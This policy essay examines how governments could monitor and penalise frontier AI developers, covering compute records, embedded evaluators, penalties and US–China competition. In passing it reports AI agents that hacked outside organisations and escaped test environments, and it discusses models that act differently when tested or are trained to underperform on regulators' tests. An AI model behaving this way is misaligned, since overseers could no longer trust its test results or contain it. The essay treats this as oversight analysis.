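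Aviation regulators have also learned from a century of crashes. There has been no AI catastrophe to study, so minor incidents are more valuable. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation has not been proved. A regulator who could see every such incident at every company could estimate risk far better than outsiders can now.

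A frontier model may be out of date within months, so an evaluation that takes four months could end after the company has replaced the model. Findings about a company's habits, such as whether it investigates alarms from its monitoring system, stay useful for longer.

Trade secrets make monitoring harder because the details a company most wants to hide can be the ones that determine its risk. A person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that this has led to disputes and redactions (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Bank examiners see confidential information because the law binds them to secrecy. An AI regulator could have the same access on the same terms, though the public would then have to trust its conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

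An AI model may act differently when its instructions look like a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected laboratory conditions. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of safety, and evaluators also need records of what the model did in ordinary use.

### What makes it easier

There are only a few frontier developers, compared with thousands of American banks, and their data centres are hard to hide. Ansari notes that electricity meters can detect large groups of chips and that infrared images can reveal undeclared sites by their heat. It isn't possible to tell AI training from, say, a climate simulation by electricity use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often such detection gives false alarms.

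Developers also keep digital records of almost everything, including code, training data, experiments and the actions of their AI agents. Inspectors could search these records far more thoroughly than they could search a factory. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could help with the search, since an auditor can delete an AI assistant's memory after it has read confidential files.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the current limits of that help. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

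### Company reports and cloud records

Today's laws rely mainly on what developers report about themselves. Reports are cheap and give inspectors something to check, but someone still has to check them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn that companies have growing reasons to obscure their results. They found that neither the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, nor the 2023 US executive order had developed practical ways to gather evidence, such as random spot checks.

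They propose monitoring developers through compute providers, the companies that rent out data-centre capacity. Airlines already check passengers' identities for governments, and banks keep records that help detect money laundering. A compute provider could similarly verify who its large customers are, record how much compute they use, and cut off any that break the rules. The revoked 2023 order had begun to require identity checks for foreign customers.

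Providers already hold much of the necessary information because they need it for billing. They can probably use the number of chips, the running time and the traffic between chips to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the customer has used, without reading the customer's data. They can't tell what data went into the model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

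Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but Ansari found no systematic tests against customers who try to disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy may produce many false alarms. If 20 out of 1,000 large jobs are AI training, and the software is wrong about 5% of jobs of either kind, it would correctly flag 19 of the 20 but also wrongly flag 49 other jobs.

A customer could also split a training run between providers. The open model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and according to a calculation Ansari cites, its developers could in theory have presented this as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. The providers would notice only if they shared information about their customers.

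These checks are weakest for the leading developers, because some own their data centres and others have close partnerships with the companies that do. The provider may therefore be checking itself or an important partner. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that supplies its own compute, but self-checking would still need an outside inspector. Cloud records are therefore more useful for spotting a new developer approaching the frontier than for policing those already there.

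### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with close to an employee's access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators. Anthropic said evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff, and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access".

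Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows what the main evaluators may do.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal systems; no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
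| SecureBio at Anthropic | The section of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | A narrow review, which it needs Anthropic's permission to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Chooses its own priorities, but only within that run |
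| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise in METR's case. It can't veto METR's findings. It can remove information in a few defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the removed information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far.

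OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. Its evaluators can see unreleased models, source code and training data when needed for an assessment, but they can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Their work also covers only selected topics. The company said no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

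A rule on pace would also require checking how a company divides its compute between customers, safety and capability research, which none of the tasks in the table covers. To check that a company meets minimum shares, an auditor would need direct access to records of which job ran on which chips, and perhaps equipment that measures traffic on the data centre's network.

The number of people also limits monitoring. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six people who also design their own tests will leave much of the company's work unread. Krell sells security services, so he would benefit from more demand for them, but the Hugging Face investigation ran into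 the same problem.

Both companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic will pay for an evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers have given it free access to their models, and it would lose access to a company's models if that company stopped cooperating.

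A law could require AI developers to pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluators. American national banks pay fees to their supervisor but don't select their examiners, and AI developers could pay into a similar fund. The regulator would assign the evaluators and decide what they may see. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are useful trials of how outsiders can work inside a developer, but poor evidence of how a company would treat an inspector who could order it to stop.

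### Employees who report violations

Employees may know about a violation long before an inspector finds it. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, if the penalties for cheating are harsh.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret training run when more people know about it. If each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92% when 50 people know and 23% when five do. Whistleblowers are therefore a good check on large violations today, but they will be a weaker one if AI agents take over work that used to need dozens of engineers.

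Each person's chance of reporting also depends on what happens to those who report. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Zvi doesn't judge whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may discourage other employees from talking to outsiders.

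The terms of an evaluation can also discourage employees from speaking to evaluators. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve the company before discussing anything of substance. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The restriction on publishing guards against rumours, but the requirement to involve the company removes the privacy that a nervous employee would want. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and a law could require them to.

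### How ready the technology is

Technical checks could reduce the need to trust a company's records. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step readiness scale. "Deployable" ones already have working systems or prototypes, "near-term" ones need only engineering, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and the rest are speculative. The table lists some of them.

| Mechanism | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
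|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Whether chips and sites match the company's declarations | Deployable | Takes many inspectors and isn't continuous |
| Electricity monitoring | That a large site is running | Deployable for rough checks | Can't identify the type of work |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Special equipment might relay false signals |
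| Secure areas inside chips | That a stated program ran, without revealing its contents | Requires R&D | Existing versions don't cover many chips working together |
| Training records that inspectors can replay | That a model came from the declared run | Requires R&D | No method is yet both efficient and provably secure |
| Tamper-proof meters | How much computation a chip has done | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
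| Approval keys held by several parties | That nobody started a run alone | Speculative | No prototype |

An inspector could check a training run by replaying parts of it. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters and records the data used between copies. The inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the training from the copy at its start, and checks that the result matches the next copy. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 5% of them, replaying 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That takes 6% of the original run's compute, which would be a large amount for a frontier model.

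The technology for enforcing a domestic rule only has to be secure enough to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Ansari expects companies to attack such systems mainly through software, for example by altering the programs that control a chip. Existing techniques such as signed software can in principle stop this. Checks between states would have to withstand physical attacks by much better-equipped opponents.

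A government that wanted to limit the pace of AI in 2027 would have to rely on inspectors, company records, electricity data and employees. That may be enough for a handful of cooperative companies. Better chips could later make the inspections cheaper and less intrusive.

### Why the speed of news matters

Monitoring also tells developers whether their rivals are slowing down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study how quickly developers need to learn this. Two firms improve their technology until they choose to stop permanently. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built. The hidden information in this model is whether a rival has stopped, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it is progress.

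If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a level of technology that neither will exceed. At that level, a firm whose rival has stopped is better off stopping too, because the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will follow at once, so it loses nothing by stopping first.

Now suppose the news takes time. A firm that stops first loses ground while its rival carries on, and the danger continues until the rival notices. In the paper's main example, profits grow at rate α with a firm's own technology and shrink at rate β with its rival's, the hazard is λ, and the firms discount the future at rate r. Stopping first is better than racing forever if the average delay is shorter than

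(λ − α + β) / (rα).

With the paper's values of r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the limit is 15 units of time, which don't correspond to months or years. The table applies the paper's formulas to other delays and gives each payoff as a multiple of the firm's current profit rate.

| Average delay before the rival notices | Payoff from stopping first | Payoff if both race forever |
|---|---|---|
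| 20 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 1.18 |
| None | 10.00 | 1.18 |

If the delay is longer than 15, the firms may both stop or may race until there is a disaster, but if it is shorter, they always stop eventually. Even then, each firm would prefer the other to stop first, so they may go somewhat too far before either stops. When news travels fast, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

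The limit of 15 on the average delay is lenient because the example is so dangerous. At that limit, the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before a disaster, but stopping first still breaks even because survival is worth so much more than racing. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the limit falls to 7, so firms that think the danger is modest will stop only if the rival would notice sooner.

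Faster news can also backfire when firms hardly trust each other. The paper allows for each firm to suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the rival learns. Suppose each firm sees a one in 12 chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average delay in news is longer than about 2.3, the firms can still agree to stop on the same date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would take too long. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, the wait is short enough that each firm holds out for proof and neither stops. Below 0.56, news arrives so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile. According to the paper's formulas, more transparency destroys the agreement in this example only if each firm puts the chance between about 7% and 12%, so this exception to the case for openness is narrow.

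The model gives regulators a reason to report quickly as well as accurately. If an auditor visits once a year, a change in a company's behaviour will go unnoticed for six months on average, compared with about two weeks if the checks are monthly. The regulator could immediately publish whether each developer is keeping to its limit, which would inform rivals without revealing trade secrets, and leave the details for a longer report. A common rule spares developers from deciding who goes first, but each still needs to know that the others are complying.

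The model leaves out the possibility of restarting, but real pauses are reversible. OpenAI, for example, resumed training after 11 days. Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat of restarting could help firms stop earlier, but it could also keep a race going past the level where they would otherwise have stopped. The result also changes if the technology stays dangerous after development ends. Stopping then prevents only further increases in risk, so a danger that is severe but constant gives firms no reason to stop. Firms that already face a high risk of losing everything have less to protect, and prompt news about a rival may not change their minds.

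## Set penalties that outweigh the gain from breaking the rule

Finding a secret training run achieves little unless the developer then loses more than it gained. The fines in today's AI laws are probably too small to cause such a loss, and regulators would impose them too slowly. No regulator has yet fined a frontier developer under the threshold laws, so this judgement rests on arithmetic, two cases from pollution control, and a formal model of why regulators enforce rules.

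### When a penalty deters

A developer that cares only about money will obey a rule if

pF > G,

where G is what it would gain by breaking the rule, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that a regulator detects the violation and proves it. If breaking the rule is worth $1 billion and p is 50%, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion. If p is 10%, it has to exceed $10 billion.

Delay makes the condition harder to meet. If the developer pays T months later and discounts the future at a rate of r per month, the condition becomes

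pSF / (1 + r)^T > G,

where S is the chance that the developer still has to pay when the time comes. At the 0.25% a month that Gan assumes, a two-year delay reduces the weight of a fine by only 6%, so discounting hardly matters. S matters much more. By the time the fine is due, a developer that lost the race may be bankrupt, and one that won may barely notice the cost. A new government may have repealed the law. There may also have been a catastrophe, after which nobody would collect fines. In Gan's more dangerous scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, so a fine due after the takeoff period has at most a 25% chance of being paid.

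### What the largest fines would cost

The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same maximum applies if a developer withholds information or refuses access to its model, so a company can't reduce its maximum fine by hiding evidence.

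Anthropic is a useful example because its revenue figures are public. An unnamed source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put its run rate above $65 billion a year at the end of July. A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year and is not an audited figure. A penalty of 3% of $65 billion would be $1.95 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $0.98 billion, or about 18% of one month's revenue.

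*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), citing a company filing, reports that the run rate had risen to $81 billion by November. The maximum fine on that amount would be $2.43 billion, and the expected cost would be $1.22 billion. The expected cost would still equal 18% of a month's revenue, or five and a half days' worth, because the fine rises in proportion to revenue.

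But the law uses the previous year's actual turnover, which makes a large difference for a company growing this fast. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The table assumes that the Commission counts back from the date of its decision, as it does in competition cases, and that Anthropic earned revenue at the November run rate from October to December.

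| Year of the decision | Turnover that counts | Maximum fine | Expected cost at 50% detection | Share of a month's revenue at the November run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $4.59 billion | $0.14 billion | $0.07 billion | 1% |
| 2027 | About $53.5 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion | 12% |

Waiting a few weeks for the new year would therefore raise the maximum fine almost twelvefold. For a fast-growing developer, a later fine is larger but may come too late to affect the race.

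The American state penalties are far smaller. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. A company with $81 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about six and a half minutes and $3 million in under 20. Even 100 violations at the California maximum would cost it less than half a day's revenue. Illinois will also require a yearly audit from 2028, which should make violations more likely to be detected, even if its fines deter companies no more than the other states' fines do.

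These sums may be enough to make a company publish a transparency report, which costs little, but a limit on pace would be much more tempting to break. In Gan's baseline, a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize enough to be worth 2.5% of everything it expects to hold. If that were a hypothetical $1 trillion, the head start would be worth $25 billion. At a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $50 billion, about 20 times the European maximum for a company with $81 billion of revenue. In Gan's less dangerous scenario, arriving early matters less, but the fine would still have to exceed $6 billion.

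Gan's contest sensitivity is an assumption, so these amounts are only illustrations. The calculation also leaves out the customers and staff a developer could lose, and the lawsuits it could face, if it were caught. But the gap is wide enough that a legislature shouldn't rely on a fine of 3% of turnover to enforce a limit on pace.

Christoph suggests using random audits and penalties that rise with each offence to enforce his proposed market in compute permits, so that complying costs less than evading. Rising penalties work well against a company that expects to face the same rule for decades, but less well in a race, where a developer may need to break the rule only once.

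### Penalties that act during the race

A regulator could take away time instead of money. Suppose a developer gains one month by secretly exceeding a limit on research, and the regulator has a probability p of catching the violation and suspending the developer's capability research for M months. The developer expects to lose pM months, so the suspension deters the violation if M is greater than 1/p. For each month gained, the suspension would have to last more than two months if the chance of detection is 50%, and more than five if it is 20%.

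If the penalty is a suspension, the regulator doesn't need to know what winning the race is worth, because the penalty and the gain are both measured in time. In a close race, each month matters more to a company, whether it is gained or lost. Rivals would also benefit from a suspension, which gives them a reason to report violations they hear about.

| Penalty | What the violator loses | How fast it can take effect | Main weakness |
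|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money | Months or years, after a hearing and perhaps an appeal | Small compared with the prize |
| Suspended training or research | Time against its rivals | Hours after an order | Needs a legal power to act before the final ruling |
| Withdrawn compute | The ability to train or run models | Hours if it rents the chips; longer if it owns them | May cut off customers who did nothing wrong |
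| Blocked sales | Revenue in that market | Days or weeks | Leaves internal research running |
| Personal liability | Managers' money, careers or freedom | Years to reach a verdict, though the threat works earlier | Hard to prove who knew |

Only the middle three penalties can take effect quickly enough to change the race. Suspending research best suits a rule on pace because it can be done without interrupting customers' services or safety work. Withdrawing compute is more disruptive, but it would be a useful backup if a developer ignored the suspension.

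Blocking a developer's sales could backfire. Unless the regulator also limited capability research, the developer could move the chips that had served customers to that research, and might speed up despite losing revenue. The threat of blocked sales works better against a company that depends on current sales than against one whose investors will fund it until it wins the race.

Gan's work suggests that a late pause can raise the risk by leaving a company with a dangerous model for longer. A suspended developer should therefore have to move the freed compute to safety research, and perhaps withdraw its most dangerous models. A mistaken suspension could let a rival win the race, and compensation might not make up for that. The law would need to let the regulator suspend a developer at once but give the developer a court hearing within days.

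Personal liability works differently, because a company can pay an executive's fine but can't serve the executive's prison sentence. American law makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports, and they face up to 10 years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report and up to 20 for doing so wilfully. A compute law could require the same for compute accounts. This would mainly deter deliberate lies, since an executive who certified a wrong figure in good faith wouldn't be committing a crime.

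Current law does little of this. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it doesn't mention stopping a training run. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request, but again by at most 3% of turnover.

### Automatic penalties for acid rain

The US Acid Rain Program shows what strict enforcement can achieve when measurement is good. Congress created it in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. It covered 110 mostly coal-burning plants from 1995, and almost all fossil-fuel plants above a small size from 2000. Each plant received allowances, each for one ton of sulphur dioxide, which it could save or trade with other plants.

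Enforcement worked in four steps:

1. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and the operators sent hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter.
2. If a monitor failed, the operator had to fill the gap with an estimate that became higher the longer and more often the monitor was out of service. Broken equipment therefore cost the operator allowances.
3. After the end of each year, operators had a short period to buy any allowances they lacked. The agency then deducted one allowance for every ton emitted.
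4. An operator that was short owed $2,000 per ton, an amount that rose with inflation. It also lost an allowance from the following year for each excess ton. The penalty was automatic, so the agency didn't have to prove intent or negotiate the amount.

For most of the program's first decade, an allowance cost between $100 and $200. At $150, an operator that emitted an extra ton without an allowance saved $150 but risked losing $2,150. Cheating would have paid only if the chance of detection was below 7%. The actual chance was far higher because every chimney had a monitor.

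All the covered plants complied in the first phase, and compliance stayed above 99% afterwards. In 1995 the plants emitted about 5.3 million tons, almost 40% less than their allowances permitted. Power plants' emissions fell from nearly 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010.

The penalties were only partly responsible. Cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from the western states affordable, so complying cost less than Congress expected, and later rules contributed to the fall in emissions by 2010. The program is strong evidence that companies comply when measurement is reliable and cheating costs many times what it saves. It is weaker evidence about rules that are expensive to obey, as a limit on frontier research would be.

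AI regulators could still copy two of its features. One is an automatic penalty, such as a fixed number of days' suspension for each million chip-hours above the limit. The Commission, by contrast, can fine an AI developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The other is the treatment of missing data. If a law counted every chip-hour that a developer couldn't account for as capability research, a developer that failed to trace 5% of its compute would use up the entire 5% allowance in the AI Futures Project's example. Developers would then have a strong reason to keep good records, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove how the untraced compute was used.

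### How Volkswagen passed the test

Power-plant monitors measured real operation, but American regulators approved new cars mainly through laboratory tests. Volkswagen exploited this by selling about 11 million diesel cars worldwide between 2008 and 2015, nearly 600,000 of them in the United States, with software that recognised the test from signs such as steering-wheel movement. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

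Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable equipment on board. They published their results in 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults, and it recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

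The threat to block its sales led Volkswagen to admit wrongdoing before it was fined. In 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, and a court sentenced one of its managers to seven years in prison. The scandal eventually cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion, including what it spent buying back cars.

A penalty that large failed to deter the company, perhaps because the people responsible expected to escape detection. If they had put the chance of being caught at 5%, their expected loss from a $30 billion penalty would have been only $1.5 billion. Nobody knows what chance they assumed, but the cars passed official tests for years.

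Cheating on a test should carry a larger penalty than failing it, because deception can make a violation harder to detect. If deception lowers the chance of detection from 50% to 10%, the penalty has to be five times as large to deter the same violation. An AI law could set a moderate penalty for a developer that exceeds a limit and reports it, and a much larger one for a developer that falsifies its records or trains a model to underperform on the regulator's tests.

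### What the EU has enforced so far

The European Commission gained the power to fine AI developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. More than 30 companies received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market, and others training data and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

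Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI rules, found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies' replies to the formal requests arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

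On 4 December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. By early December, the EU had therefore begun to use its binding powers but had not opened formal proceedings against either company or fined them.

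The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about what the exemption covers. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. Under that reading, the act may cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't cover a dangerous training run that stayed contained. A limit on pace would have to cover training and internal research explicitly.

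A case that opens in January 2027 could take years. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that the Commission opened several cases soon after that law took effect but imposed no fines in the first year. The Commission's first fine under the law, against the social network X, came in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. That is longer than the full-speed takeoff in Gan's scenario, which lasts only 18 months.

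Draft EU rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This would stop a developer from escaping a fine by dragging out the case, but it wouldn't help a regulator act during the race.

A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments legally binding and close the matter. Christoph thinks this could produce results without years of litigation, but warns that accepting vague commitments would lead developers to think the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

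### A regulator that can keep up

The chance of punishment depends on the regulator's staff as well as its legal powers. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Christoph cites a report from Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. A small team might manage one or two large cases but would struggle to check several developers' compute accounts every month.

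A regulator's lack of capacity does the most harm when the law lets a developer proceed if the regulator misses a deadline. In June 2026, OpenAI published such a proposal for the United States, which would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model if the center missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

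Suppose the center has 30 days for each evaluation and enough staff for two at a time. If five developers submit models on the same day, three can release theirs without an evaluation. A developer worried that its model would fail would have a reason to submit when the center was busiest, and a legislature could weaken the rule just by cutting the center's budget.

Under the opposite default, no model could go on sale without approval. An understaffed center would then hold back safe models along with dangerous ones, and officials might approve models hastily to clear the queue. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator extend its deadline once, pause it while waiting for information from a developer, and charge developers enough to pay for the staff. An existing limit on pace should stay in force until the regulator decides.

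Unclear terms also make punishment less likely, because a regulator can't prove a violation without a clear definition of one. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal ties evaluations and liability to "severe risk" without defining it. The center would develop the missing tests together with the companies it evaluates, so those companies could influence what counts as a failure. Khan also warns Congress against overriding the state laws before the federal system works, since developers would then face neither set of penalties.

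### Why a regulator might not enforce the rule

Even a capable regulator needs a reason to enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this with three groups: users who decide whether to adopt AI, developers who decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators who decide whether to enforce them. Members of each group tend to copy whoever in it is doing best.

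In another version of the deterrence condition, developers comply when the penalty, multiplied by the share of users who adopt AI and the share of regulators who enforce the rules, exceeds the cost of safety. If no regulator enforces them, even a large penalty has no effect.

Let c be a regulator's cost of enforcing, v its extra cost of punishing a violator, x the share of users who adopt AI, and y the share of developers who comply. Compared with doing nothing, a regulator that enforces gains

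−c − x(1 − y)v.

In the model, regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules, so enforcement always leaves them with less money, and they stop enforcing.

Alalawi and colleagues test two remedies. In the first, the government pays a reward, b, for each violator caught, and the gain from enforcing becomes

−c + x(1 − y)(b − v).

In the second, regulators' records are public, and users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good one. A regulator that doesn't enforce then loses its funding, R, which depends on adoption. The gain becomes

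−c + Rx + x(1 − y)(b − v).

The table uses invented values of c = 1, v = 1, b = 5 and R = 3, and assumes every user is willing to adopt AI under a good regulator.

| Share of developers who comply | Gain from enforcing with no remedy | With a reward for catching violators | With the reward and a public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | 3 | 6 |
| 50% | −1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 75% | −1.25 | 0 | 3 |
| 100% | −1 | −1 | 2 |

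The reward for catching violators shrinks as the regulator succeeds, because there are fewer violators left to catch. In this example, enforcement stops being worthwhile for the regulator once three quarters of developers comply. A public record keeps regulators enforcing the rule even when every developer complies, provided that enforcement costs less than the funding it protects.

The model fits private auditors better than government agencies. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays may well lose business by being strict, whereas the legislature funds a government agency, whose staff may care about safety. Users are also poorly placed to uphold a rule on training, because an unreleased AI model has no users, and a catastrophe could harm people who never chose to use AI. A legislature would have to judge the regulator's record on their behalf.

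The costs in the model can also be political. Bloomberg notes that formal EU cases could worsen relations with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. A possible trade dispute gives the Commission a reason to hesitate to punish a developer, even if its case is strong. Automatic penalties would help, because officials wouldn't have to decide each time whether a case was worth the trouble.

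A government could also test its inspectors, as airport security agencies do when they send undercover staff through checkpoints with fake weapons. With a developer's cooperation, it could hide an undeclared job in the compute records and see whether the inspectors found it. Rewarding inspectors for finding planted violations as well as real ones would give them a reason to keep looking even when every developer complied.

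## Deal with rivals the rule does not reach

A suspension that delays an American developer by two months gives foreign rivals, which the rule does not cover, two months to gain on it. Opponents of strict national rules object that a country that slows its own developers will lose the lead to another. In practice they mean China, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models. The objection is weaker if the American lead is long, if China's progress depends on copying American work, or if China would accept a limit of its own. The evidence on these points consists of forecasters' estimates, unsigned treaties and a few months of diplomacy.

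### How much time the lead could buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead China by four to eight months in raw capability. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if they stopped altogether. Much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in America and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

At their usual pace, Chinese developers would close the gap in four to eight months. If they took a year instead, they would be working at a third to two thirds of that pace. The estimate therefore assumes that copying accounts for the rest of their usual speed, which is also a third to two thirds.

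Copying also affects whether slowing down is better than stopping. Suppose the lead is six months, American developers slow to a fraction s of their normal speed, and Chinese developers continue at a fraction c of that same normal speed. Chinese developers catch up after 6/(c − s) months. By then, American developers are (1 − s) × 6/(c − s) months behind their original schedule, which is the delay the lead allows.

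| Chinese speed while the US slows | Delay if the US halts | Delay at a quarter of normal speed | Delay at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of normal | 12 months | 18 months | No limit |
| Three quarters of normal | 8 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Normal | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

If Chinese developers don't need American work, the United States can delay by exactly the length of its lead, however it spreads the slowdown. If they do need it, a gentle slowdown gains more time than a halt. The top row overstates the benefit of gentle slowdowns, though, because Chinese developers could still copy whatever progress American developers made.

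In Gan's race model, even a 12-month delay under a common rule leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe. That figure excludes foreign developers. A Chinese company that caught up and kept advancing would create a danger that no American rule could limit.

### Is the gap really that size?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. This estimate agrees well with the AI Futures Project's range, but the variation affects how long American developers could halt before Chinese developers caught up. If Chinese developers worked at half speed during the halt, they would take eight months to close a four-month gap and 28 months to close a 14-month gap.

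Both estimates mainly compare models' capabilities, so they provide little evidence of how fast Chinese developers would advance if American developers stopped. The figure of a year is a judgement that nobody can check, because American developers have never stopped for long enough.

The gap in chips may be much longer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent was defending his government's export policy, so his remark is weak evidence for the exact size of the gap. But China could be far behind in chips and only slightly behind in models, because a developer can copy a model's abilities much more easily than a factory can copy a chip. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which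 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November.

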